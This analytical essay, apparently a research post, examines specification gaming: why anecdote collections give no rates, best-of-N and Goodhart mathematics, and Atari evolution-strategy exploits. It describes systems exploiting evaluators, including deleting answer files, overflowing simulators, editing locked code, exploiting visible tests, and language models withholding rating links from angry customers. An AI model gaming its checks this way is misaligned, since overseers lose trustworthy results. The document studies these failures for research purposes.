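One well-documented case is enough to prove that exploits exist. A collection also shows how varied their mechanisms are. Candidates have exploited the fitness function, the order of the test cases, the simulator's time step, an arithmetic overflow and the limited memory of their opponents' computers. A remedy for one may not prevent the others. More accurate physics, for example, would not have stopped the evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers.

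The stories also show that competent people failed to foresee particular exploits. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning of it, makes this easy to underrate. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this bias and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but the collection cannot show how often experts fail to foresee an exploit, because an expert who closes a loophole in advance usually has no story to submit. For example, Layzell ruled out circuits that picked up mains hum, but the experiment became known for circuits that picked up radio signals.

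The details of the stories are less reliable than their main points. The original publications differ from the collection on whether Feldt's aircraft landed on a runway or a ship, and on how much the evolved lens outperformed the best human design. Neither difference changes what the candidate exploited.

### Why the stories give no rate

Case reports in medicine have similar strengths and limits. Suppose ten doctors each describe a patient who took a new drug and then had liver failure. Their reports are a good reason to investigate the drug, but they do not show how dangerous it is. Ten failures would be a rate of 1 per cent among 1,000 patients and 0.001 per cent among a million. Similarly, 90 submissions would be many if the field had run 1,000 experiments and few if it had run 100,000. Nobody knows how many it has run, or how many produced no exploit.

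Researchers in artificial evolution can follow up an anecdote more easily than doctors can. A doctor may be unable to rule out other causes of a patient's liver failure, but an experimenter can usually find out why the winner scored highly by inspecting it. The experimenter can also repeat the search from 100 new starting points and count how many runs end in the same exploit.

The collected stories rarely include such counts. Lehman and colleagues report that Krčah's search "occasionally" produced towers and that NERO's robots "consistently" learned to climb walls. The clearest figures in the studies behind their collection are for results that were not exploits. Grabowski and colleagues' step counter evolved in one of 50 populations. In another experiment with digital organisms, by Richard Lenski and colleagues, about half of the populations evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers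 were equal. Krakovna's list has columns for the description, authors and source of each case, but not for the number of runs.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) shows what measuring the rate of specification gaming requires. The researchers built eight settings that each gave language models an opportunity to game the task, and counted how often the models took it. In one setting, a model acted as a customer service agent and had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The model could get higher ratings by withholding the link from angry customers, but it could also leave out the link by mistake. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of friendly customers who received no link from the share of angry customers who received none.

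They also varied how much reasoning a model writes while working out its answer. All six models that they tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed the tasks more often at high effort. However, the error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. A collection of anecdotes could not have shown this mixed result. The researchers put the loopholes there on purpose, so the rates measure how often a model exploits an available loophole, not how many ordinary tasks contain one.

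Anecdotes remain common in research on language models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has described models that exploited visible test cases instead of completing the intended task. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite these cases as examples and add that they are "not prevalence estimates".

### Which exploits become stories

Before an exploit reaches a collection, the search has to find it, it usually has to beat the other candidates, and somebody has to recognise it and think it worth reporting.

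Experimenters tend to inspect only the best candidate, so they usually miss an exploit that scores lower than a genuine solution. A search may find a loophole in every run without anyone noticing, if something else always scores higher. The anecdotes therefore give little information about how often an exploit is the best candidate in a run, and even less about how often a search finds one.

Experimenters are also more likely to recognise an exploit when something looks odd. Feldt became suspicious because excellent controllers appeared too soon, and Krčah's somersaulting creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as earlier ones. The robot arm with the disabled motor attracted attention because evolution took five times as long as before. An exploit that raises the score by a plausible few per cent doesn't look odd, so experimenters may publish it as a real improvement.

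Striking cases are more likely to be kept and retold. Sims kept the cheating creatures as outtakes, and Lehman and colleagues say such stories provide comic relief in talks. Suppose a field has produced ten absurd exploits and 490 dull ones. If people retell half of the absurd ones and one in 50 of the dull ones, they retell about 15 stories, five of them absurd. Absurd exploits then make up a third of the stories but only 2 per cent of the cases, so a collection like this exaggerates how severe exploits typically are.

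People fix most dull bugs without recording them. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, as if there had been no others, and that reviewers often punish authors who depart from this. In 1998, Feldt described the aircraft simulator and the results of 80 runs without mentioning the overflow. Feldt did write that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, but not that an error had already occurred.

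How closely experimenters inspect a result may also depend on the size of the search. Running many computers for a week is expensive, so several people may study the winner, while a student may only glance at the result of a ten-minute run. Suppose one winner in ten is an exploit, whatever the size of the search. If experimenters inspect 90 per cent of the winners from large searches and 30 per cent of those from small searches, they will find exploits in 9 per cent of the large searches and 3 per cent of the small ones. Large searches would then seem three times as prone to gaming. The bias could also run the other way, since a very large search can produce more high-scoring candidates than anyone has time to inspect.

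Some of these biases understate the problem rather than exaggerate it. Researchers fix some exploits without reporting them and fail to recognise others, so the true number of cases is certainly higher than the number of stories, and probably much higher. But the rate still cannot be estimated, because the number of experiments is also unknown.

### How a constant rate produces a growing list

A list of failures can grow quickly even if the failures are no more likely than before. Suppose that 5 per cent of experiments produce an exploit, one exploit in ten becomes a story, and one in 100 is extreme. Suppose also that the number of experiments per year quadruples every decade:

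| Year | Experiments | Exploits | New stories | Chance of at least one extreme exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2005 | 800 | 40 | 4 | 33% |
| 2015 | 3,200 | 160 | 16 | 80% |

The number of new stories per year rises sixteenfold, even though each experiment is as safe as before. The worst case of the year also tends to become more severe because there are more cases. If better methods had halved the exploit rate by 2015, there would still be eight new stories that year, eight times as many as in 1995. If a call for anecdotes doubled the share of exploits that became stories, the list would grow twice as fast.

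People read trends from such lists. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, describe an earlier timeline by Yampolskiy as highlighting an "exponentially increasing frequency and severity" of AI failures. The timeline contained several dozen cases of many kinds, from a period when the use of AI was growing rapidly. The 2019 paper's own examples come almost entirely from 2016 to 2019. Because the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting, Scott and Yampolskiy deliberately include a broad range of cases, among them a security flaw in Intel's chips. If the person compiling a list widens the definition over time, that also increases the number of recorded failures.

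The dates on Krakovna's list show how misleading this kind of trend can be. Of the first 52 entries in the 2024 copy, 27 date from 2017 to 2019 and only one is more recent. It is more likely that people were looking for examples around the time the list appeared than that specification gaming surged and then almost vanished just as AI systems became much more widely used. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, reports several new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". Some entries also carry the date of a retelling. The list dates Punch's overlapping carbon atoms to 2018, the year Lehman and colleagues published the story.

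A trend in the rate of specification gaming would be meaningful only if someone had counted successes and failures in the same way throughout. To connect the trend with the amount of search, they would also have to vary the search budget while keeping the evaluator the same. The contributors to these collections did neither, and most had no reason to, since they were trying to get an experiment to work.

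### How common the practitioners think it is

Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners", though they do not claim to have measured how often this happens. They also say their list of such cases is far from exhaustive, and that even experienced researchers sometimes get comical results when they first try a new simulation.

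This is informed testimony and deserves some weight. The contributors worked in different laboratories, with different software and on unrelated problems, so the difficulty is not limited to a few careless groups. If the pattern were very rare, so many of them probably would not recognise it.

However, the claim compares one kind of surprise with others, so it doesn't show how often the mismatch occurs. Suppose half of all surprises are of this kind. If 2 per cent of experiments surprise the people running them, the mismatch occurs in 1 per cent of experiments, and if 80 per cent do, it occurs in 40 per cent. We can't settle even the comparison from the collection, because the organisers chose its contents. The category for badly specified fitness functions has five headings, the fewest of the four categories, although several of those headings contain more than one story.

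Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised. This would supply some of the missing denominators, especially if the survey asked about specific experiments rather than whole careers. But it would still miss exploits that nobody noticed, and it would count surprises unrelated to gaming.

### Budgets and discovery times

The stories contain a little information about how much search an exploit needs. No story under Lehman and colleagues' 11 headings on exploits gives the number of candidates the search had scored when the exploit appeared, and only three indicate even roughly when it appeared. The original publications add some figures. The table also includes the step counter, which is not an exploit, as an example of a late discovery.

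| Case | Size of the search | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling and twitching creatures | 15,000 to 30,000 candidates per published run | not stated |
| Feldt's overflowing brake controllers | 200,000 candidates per published run | "almost immediately" |
| Thompson's circuits that copied their input | 250,000 candidates in the published run | by generation 220, or about 11,000 candidates |
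| The program that deleted the answer files | not stated | after several generations |
| Ofria's organisms that hid their copying speed | not stated | after copying rates had stayed level for a time |
| Layzell's radios | 20 runs | not stated |
| Grabowski and colleagues' step counter | 50 populations of up to 3,600 organisms | around generation 9,625, in one population |

These figures are only a rough guide. Sims and Feldt published the sizes of later runs, which may have differed from those that found the exploits. Thompson's figure comes from a run in which the corrected score no longer rewarded copying the input, although the best circuit was still mostly doing so at generation 220.

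Even so, several exploits needed little search. Feldt's controllers and the program that deleted the files appeared near the start of their runs. Sims's searches were all small, with 100 generations taking about three hours on a parallel computer from the early 1990s. These cases weaken the claim that specification gaming is mainly a problem of very large searches, and they give experimenters with little computing power a reason to run the checks too.

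The early discoveries do not rule out that a larger budget makes an exploit more likely when the evaluator stays the same. If almost every run finds a loophole within a few generations, more search can hardly raise the probability of finding it, but the same evaluator may contain other loopholes that take much longer to find. Ofria's organisms needed time to evolve their response to the test, and the step counter took thousands of generations even though the researchers had 50 populations running. Longer searches may also find more severe exploits, but nobody measured how severity changed as the runs continued.

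The stories probably also over-represent easy exploits. Experimenters often test a new evaluator in short runs, and when a suspicious winner appears, they stop and fix the evaluator. They then don't see what the original evaluator would have rewarded after another million candidates. Exploits that take longer to find can be reported only if someone runs the search long enough.

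## The argument that more search finds more and worse exploits

Even without counts, there is a general argument that larger searches should find more exploits. It has four premises:

1. The search space contains candidates that exploit the evaluator.
2. The search can reach them.
3. Some of them outscore the best genuine solution found so far.
4. Selection keeps whatever scores highest.

Together these imply that a larger search is more likely to find an exploit and more likely to return one as its highest-scoring result. Predicting how bad the exploit will be also requires an assumption about how the evaluator's errors are distributed.

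### Finding an exploit

The anecdotes show that many evaluators contain exploits, but some may contain none. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that a formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A search against one can therefore run for any length of time without returning an invalid proof. In the token study by Oved and colleagues, three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task, while the other two, for geometry problems, checked the whole output.

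Suppose that an evaluator does have exploits, that the search draws its candidates independently, and that each candidate is an exploit with probability p. The chance that N candidates include no exploit is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so:

discovery probability = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of hitting the exploit, a search has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it within 10,000 candidates, 63 per cent within a million and nearly 100 per cent within ten million. When the number of candidates, N, is well below 1/p, the chance is roughly Np, so doubling a small search budget roughly doubles the risk.

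The formula can mislead when p differs between tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with correct answers instead of exploits. A small language model solved the average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 per cent of them, but the model's measured success rates imply only 61 per cent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The same should hold for exploits. If one evaluator in ten has an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 candidates and the other nine have none, the average p is one in a million. The formula then predicts that 63 per cent of million-candidate searches will find an exploit, but only 10 per cent would.

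Evolution also departs from the formula because its candidates descend from one another. Suppose an exploit needs three particular changes, each supplied by one mutation in 1,000. A random candidate has a one-in-a-billion chance of having all three. If each change raises the score, selection spreads it before the next one appears, and evolution needs only a few thousand candidates. Sims's falling creatures had a path like this. But if the first two changes lower the score, selection tends to remove them, and evolution may do no better than random draws.

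A more general formula replaces p with h<sub>i</sub>, the chance that candidate i is an exploit given that none of the earlier ones was:

discovery probability = 1 − (1 − h<sub>1</sub>)(1 − h<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − h<sub>N</sub>)

Extending a run can never lower this probability, but it may barely raise it. If the population has settled in a region with no path to an exploit, each further h<sub>i</sub> is close to zero. After the first discovery, exploits can become common quickly because offspring inherit them. In the worst of Oved and colleagues' runs on transaction scheduling, more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

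### The race between an exploit and a genuine solution

A search that finds an exploit selects it only if that exploit scores highest. Suppose again that candidates are independent and that one in a million is an exploit. If exploits outscore every genuine solution, the probability that an exploit wins equals the probability that the search finds one.

Now suppose that one candidate in 100 million is a genuine solution that scores even higher. The exploit wins only if the search has found it and has not yet found the better solution. If q is the probability of drawing the better solution:

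winner share = (1 − q)<sup>N</sup> − (1 − p − q)<sup>N</sup>

| Candidates | Winner share if the exploit scores highest | Winner share if a rarer genuine solution scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% | 63% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 90% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 37% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | almost 0% |

In the last column, the winner share peaks at about 95 per cent near 4.6 million candidates and then falls. Up to a million candidates, the two columns differ by less than one percentage point. An experimenter who measured only that far could not tell whether a longer search would make exploits almost certain to win or to lose.

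If the exploit and the genuine solution both earn the maximum score and the search breaks ties at random, the winner share levels off at p/(p + q), or 99 per cent. Iyengar proves more generally that, as N grows, the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct approaches the proportion of correct candidates at the very top of the scale. An evaluator that is accurate for nearly all candidates can therefore still fail in a large search if it is inaccurate at the top of the scale.

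The fall in the last column also depends on the search continuing to look for genuine solutions. Independent draws do this automatically, but once an exploit takes over an evolving population, most new candidates are variations on the exploit. The better solution may then become much rarer than one in 100 million, which delays or prevents the fall. Separate runs help because an exploit in one population does not affect the others.

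Language-model researchers call the independent version best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the chosen answer's real quality can change as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The paper presents a theorem that the quality changes direction at most once.

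As best-of-N samples more candidates, the winner's average quality changes direction at most once if average quality, plotted against score, also changes direction at most once. Otherwise it can change direction more than once. Suppose the lower-scoring half of candidates have a real quality of 40 and the upper half 60, except that the top one in 1,000 are exploits worth 10 and the top one in a million are genuine solutions worth 95. The winner's average quality is 50 for one candidate, 59 for ten, 11 for 10,000 and 95 for ten million. A decline at one budget therefore does not show that every larger budget will be worse.

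### Severity and the tails of the error

A candidate's score can be written as its real quality plus an error, and the severity of an exploit is the size of the error in the winner's score. Selecting the highest score favours large errors even when no candidate has found a loophole. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

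How fast the error grows depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution (bell curve). It has a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, as in a power law.

Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that error is independent of quality. The table compares two kinds of error. The light-tailed one has the same distribution as quality. The heavy-tailed one is always at least 1, and exceeds any larger value x with probability 1/x³. The figures are approximate averages for the top-scoring candidate:

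| Candidates | Quality, light-tailed error | Error, light-tailed | Quality, heavy-tailed error | Error, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.04 | 135 |

Severity grows in both cases. With the light tail, quality grows equally fast, so the larger search is still worth running. With the heavy tail, the winner of the largest search is hardly better than a random candidate, despite a far higher score. One enormous error is the easiest way to reach a very high total, so selection favours error almost exclusively.

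Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result for each case. Both concern the average quality of candidates that score above a threshold t, as t rises. A larger N has a similar effect, since the best of N candidates usually comes from about the top 1/N of them. Let V be quality and X be error, with X independent of V:

- If V has a finite average, X has a certain kind of heavy tail, and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's, average quality returns to what it was before any selection. The tail condition on X is that a large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one large error. "Sufficiently lighter" means that t<sup>p</sup> × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p greater than 1.
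- If V has a finite average and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero, average quality grows without limit.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post that became part of the paper, explains that "catastrophic" in the heavy-tailed result means only that selection ends up achieving nothing. When error is independent of quality, selection cannot make the average candidate worse than a random one.

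El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze more combinations of quality and error distributions, also with independent error. When quality has an upper limit and error follows an exponential distribution, average quality rises to a plateau. With power-law error, it rises and then falls back to its starting level. If quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the score becomes a better guide to quality as it increases. In their numerical results for log-normal error, quality rises, falls and rises again, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable.

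They also show that strong selection can backfire even when score and quality are highly correlated. As a rough guide for power-law errors, they suggest that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14 per cent, far more than a search that keeps one candidate in a million would select.

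Whether an evaluator has a light or heavy tail is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are neural networks trained to rate a language model's answers, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Simulators may have heavier ones. In the earlier example of a weight on a spring, ten seconds of Euler's method with a step of 0.01 seconds multiply the energy by about e<sup>0.1ω²</sup>, where ω is the angular frequency. Suppose that ω varies between random candidates as a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 radians per second. The chance that the energy grows by more than a factor of x then falls roughly as 1/x<sup>1.25</sup>, which is a very heavy tail, even though the frequencies themselves have a light one.

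Evolution can also reach errors that independent sampling would almost never find. In this example, a frequency of 20 radians per second is ten standard deviations from the average, too rare to appear in any feasible random sample. An evolving population can reach it through a series of slightly faster twitches that each raise the score. A ceiling on the score would limit the severity but not the winner share.

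### When the error depends on the quality

The assumption that error is independent of quality suits random noise better than exploits. A schedule that leaves out 297 of 300 transactions gets an enormous error because it is so bad. Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* called the assumption implausible for this kind of reason. The reply was that the assumption is strong, but that the aim was to show that selection can fail even without any link between error and quality.

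Once quality and error are linked, light tails no longer guarantee success. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a quality between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all the others have no error. Very high scores then almost always belong to mediocre candidates with large errors, because candidates whose real quality is that high are much rarer. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need slightly less error to reach a given score. With either limit, quality stops improving. It would have grown without limit if every candidate had been equally prone to error, so measuring the best candidates more accurately makes the search less useful.

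*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two kinds of dependence between quality and error. In the first, both are normally distributed and quality varies more, and average quality keeps rising with the score even when quality and error are correlated. In the second, large errors are more common among poor candidates. Quality has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and error follows a power law. For one setting of that law, the average quality of candidates that score above a threshold m approaches 1/m² as m rises, and is about 0.0025 when m is 20, far below the average of 1 from choosing at random. This second case resembles the transaction exploit more closely than independent noise does.

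El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that average quality can even fall without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. An experimenter who checked only the average and spread of the error would not detect this difference.

### Whether exploits run out

Any computer search has a finite number of possible candidates, and so a finite number of exploits. This limits severity, because no search can find an exploit more severe than the worst one available. In Oved and colleagues' comparison, AdaEvolve's exploit appeared so early that a larger budget did not raise its score. But later runs can find the same exploit again.

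Repairs are a serious objection to the argument, because they remove exploits and experimenters rarely leave a known loophole open. But experimenters can fix only the exploits that turn up in their test runs. Suppose an evaluator has three exploits, which occur once in 1,000, once in 100,000 and once in ten million independent candidates, and the experimenter tests it with runs of 10,000 candidates. The first run will almost certainly find the most common exploit. After the experimenter fixes it, only about one run in ten will find the second, and about one in 1,000 will find the third. A final run of ten million candidates would almost certainly find the second exploit and would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding the third.

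A clean test run limits how high p, the chance that a candidate is an exploit, is likely to be. If n independent candidates include no exploit, p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 clean candidates, p could still be as high as 0.0003, enough to produce about 300 exploits in a run of a million. Evolution's candidates are not independent, so a clean test run of the same size is weaker evidence.

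A patch can also leave a related weakness open, as *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports. Winning programs had kept a model's whole working memory, so the researchers made the evaluator check how much each program kept. In a later, longer run, a high-scoring program gained its advantage by changing code that was supposed to be locked. Markers in the file showed which part the search could edit, but the search software did not enforce them and the default prompt did not mention them. The researchers discarded this program, which came from iteration 1,264, and reported one from iteration 1,073 instead.

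*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies this process with language models that look for loopholes in regulations. Retraining the model as patches accumulated kept it moving towards unexplored loopholes. With the same budget, best-of-N sampling from the original model stayed close to what that model already wrote. Multiplying the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 hardly changed the share of known loopholes that the search found. These results support the view that patching slows discovery without ending it, although regulations probably offer more loopholes than a simulator with a single narrow task.

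### Whether better search favours genuine solutions

More search also finds better genuine solutions. In the race model, these can eventually displace an exploit, depending on which kind of candidate the extra search adds.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this for programs written by language models. They drew 200 programs for each task in a programming benchmark and returned the first one that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. They then checked whether it was correct with a larger set of tests. A correct program earned one point and a wrong one incurred a penalty, which they varied. With a realistic penalty, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computation as free.

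This happens because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones. Suppose that on easy tasks half of all programs are correct and 1 per cent are wrong but pass, while on hard tasks 0.1 per cent are correct and 0.5 per cent are wrong but pass. The first few attempts mostly solve easy tasks. Later attempts mostly add passes on hard tasks, where five out of six passing programs are wrong.

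Improving the source of candidates works better than drawing more of them. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the ordinary tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. If a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. The objection is therefore fairly convincing when a search has better variation, which can make genuine solutions more common relative to exploits. It is weaker when a search runs longer with the same variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer searches give an agent more chances to find both solutions and exploits.

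### Changing the selection rule

Experimenters can choose a selection rule that doesn't always keep the highest score. Soft best-of-N, for example, picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e<sup>λ × score</sup>, where a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. Suppose that 74 candidates score 0.8 and one exploit scores 1. Ordinary best-of-N always returns the exploit, while the soft rule returns it 25 per cent of the time when λ is 16 and 6 per cent when λ is 8. But the soft rule would pass over a genuine solution with the same lead just as often.

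*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With 75 candidates per decision, soft selection helped only modestly. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers. A second network learns to predict how the reward model processes typical answers, and the method subtracts a penalty when that prediction is poor. As N grew, performance under ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell, but with the penalty it kept improving. The method may suit evolution less well, because experimenters often use evolution to find designs unlike any they have seen, and the penalty would lower the scores of those designs too.

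## Evolution strategies and the bugs in Atari games

If more search finds more exploits, a search that runs longer against the same evaluator should sometimes find an exploit it had missed earlier. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) came close to testing this in *Back to Basics*, although their aim was to compare two algorithms. They evolved neural networks to play eight Atari games and measured the results after shorter and longer training. In one game, Q\*bert, the longer training found a bug worth nearly a million points.

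Atari games are a standard test for game-playing programs. An emulator runs the original game, the network receives the screen image and controls the joystick, and the game's score is the fitness function. Most of the evaluator is therefore decades-old commercial software written to entertain people.

### One search at two budgets

The main algorithm was a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues call Canonical ES. Each candidate is a network with about 1.7 million weights. The search works as follows:

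1. Start with a random list of weights.
2. Make 798 copies of the list and add random noise to each.
3. Let each copy play one game.
4. Rank the copies by score and keep the noise that produced the best 50.
5. Average those 50 sets of noise, add the result to the list, and return to step 2.

In the average, the copy ranked i gets a weight proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i), so the best copy gets about 8 per cent of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent. Because the weight depends only on rank, a trick that only one copy finds can be lost in the averaging, however high that copy scores.

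Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 400 processors for ten hours in each run. Every processor scored two copies per round, so this was equivalent to five hours on 800 processors, and they labelled it "5 hours". They also saved the network a fifth of the way through, or after a billion frames of play if that came sooner, and labelled it "1 hour". They did three runs per game and tested each saved network by having it play 30 times from slightly different starts.

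For comparison, they wrote their own version of an evolution strategy from OpenAI. It also makes noisy copies, but it learns from all 798 of them, and the best copy has only about 0.25 per cent of the total weight. These are the mean scores for Q\*bert:

| Algorithm | Three runs after "1 hour" | Three runs after "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
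| OpenAI's algorithm | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

The paper ranks the runs by score at each time point, so the run that came first after one hour may not be the one that came first after five.

### The two Q\*bert exploits

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while avoiding enemies. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and changing all the cubes completes the level.

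The network that averaged 263,242 points completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game did not move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the score rose rapidly to nearly a million before time ran out.

The trick failed in 22 of the 30 test games, which ended with low scores, so the average of 263,242 is not a typical score. If the failed games averaged between zero and 10,000 points, the eight successful ones would have averaged between 960,000 and 987,000. A researcher who tested the network only once would have had a 73 per cent chance of missing the bug, and one who ran ten games would still have missed it about one time in 20.

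More training would probably have made the trick more reliable. If the noisy copies triggered the bug as often as the network did, about 210 of the 798 would have done so each round. All 50 places in the average would have gone to copies that triggered the bug, and those that triggered it more often would have had a better chance of a place.

In the other exploit, the agent collected some points, stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life each time, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues, in their collection of anecdotes, say the agent kept its life. The original account is probably more reliable because Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the experiment.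 If they are right, the game was working as designed and the loophole was in how it awarded points and lives. Otherwise, the agent had found a second bug.

The points gained from either exploit depend partly on how long a game may last. Chrabaszcz and colleagues stopped each game after 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes of play. An agent that can repeat a scoring loop for twice as long gains roughly twice as many points, with no further search.

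### What three runs can support

One of the three Canonical ES runs ended with the blinking-cube bug. By the standard exact method, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 to 91 per cent. Three runs would have a 2.5 per cent chance of finding the bug at least once if the true rate were 0.8 per cent, and the same chance of finding it at most once if the rate were 91 per cent. Ten successes in 30 runs would have narrowed the interval to between 17 and 53 per cent.

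The comparison between algorithms is just as weak. None of the three runs of OpenAI's algorithm had a comparable jump, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 71 per cent. If the two algorithms were equally likely to find the bug and exactly one of the six long runs found it, that run would be a Canonical ES run half the time. Canonical ES may be more likely to find such bugs because it gives its best copies more influence, but these runs can't show that.

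The comparison over time is more informative because it follows the same runs. After one hour, each of the three Canonical ES networks got exactly the same score in all 30 of its test games, so none of them was using the bug. Four hours later, one of them was using it, so in that run the extra search led to an exploit that the shorter search would not have returned. Some of the noisy copies may have triggered the bug during the first hour, but the averaged network was not yet using it.

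One in three may overstate how often this happens. Q\*bert attracts attention because it had by far the largest jump among 24 Canonical ES runs in eight games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried averaging the best 10, 20, 100, 200 and 400 copies before settling on 50 for all the games. If the huge Q\*bert score influenced that choice, it made a run with the bug more likely to appear in the main results.

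### Longer training that stayed stuck

Most of the other runs improved in ordinary ways, or very little, with the extra time. For Canonical ES, scores rose significantly between one and five hours in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for oxygen. Most of the evolved agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, until they ran out of air. The three runs averaged 1,307, 1,188 and 1,171 points after one hour, and 2,850, 1,203 and 947 after five. In the racing game Enduro, agents stayed in the middle of the road, accelerated and bounced off the cars in front. The best average rose only from 84.9 to 86.6. These agents were stuck at local optima, not gaming the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that the search has trouble leaving such simple behaviour because it scores so much better than random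 play. Novelty-seeking evolution strategies try to solve this problem.

An exploit can also be a local optimum. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes reinforcement learning agents that learned to die at a precise moment in Road Runner so that they could replay part of the first level. They scored more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. A better player would score more by continuing to the second level, so stronger search could make this exploit less common among the highest-scoring agents.

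Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found similar traps in five games. In Bank Heist, for example, bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level. The agent discovered this early, then collected the same bonus over and over for the rest of its training and never reached a good score. Longer training did not help these agents because they had stopped exploring.

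### Bugs that hurt the searcher

Stronger search can also run into bugs that lower its score. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a search method called Go-Explore, which resembles some evolutionary methods for maintaining diversity. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached in a game. It picks a promising one, returns to it by restoring the emulator's saved state, and explores from there with random actions. It adds any new situations to the archive, and when it finds a better route to a situation already there, it replaces the old route. A second phase trains a neural network to follow the best routes even when some of its commands have no effect.

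Go-Explore was especially successful in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of underground rooms, keys and traps in which rewards are rare. The best earlier score under comparable test conditions was 11,618. With some built-in knowledge of the game, such as which room the player was in, Go-Explore's networks averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Scores that high exposed an error in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that connects learning programs to the emulator. The game's score rolls over to zero at one million, and the software treats the drop as a penalty. If a player with 999,900 points earns 300 more, the display shows 200, and the software records a loss of 999,700 points. No earlier method had come close to triggering the error in this game, and Ecoffet and colleagues had to correct it before they could measure their networks' performance.

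However, less capable methods had already encountered the same bug in easier games. Toromanoff and colleagues found it in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. Their Asterix agent's scores climbed to a million and then jumped between zero and a million, even though it was playing almost perfectly. A weaker agent that never reached a million could therefore get a higher reported score.

The rollover probably also affected Go-Explore in other games. In eight of them, the average best score from its exploration phase was between 996,220 and 999,999. Asterix and Video Pinball are among the eight, which suggests that the search kept routes that stopped just short of the rollover. Q\*bert is also among them, at 999,975, but Ecoffet and colleagues do not say whether the search used the blinking cubes to reach that score.

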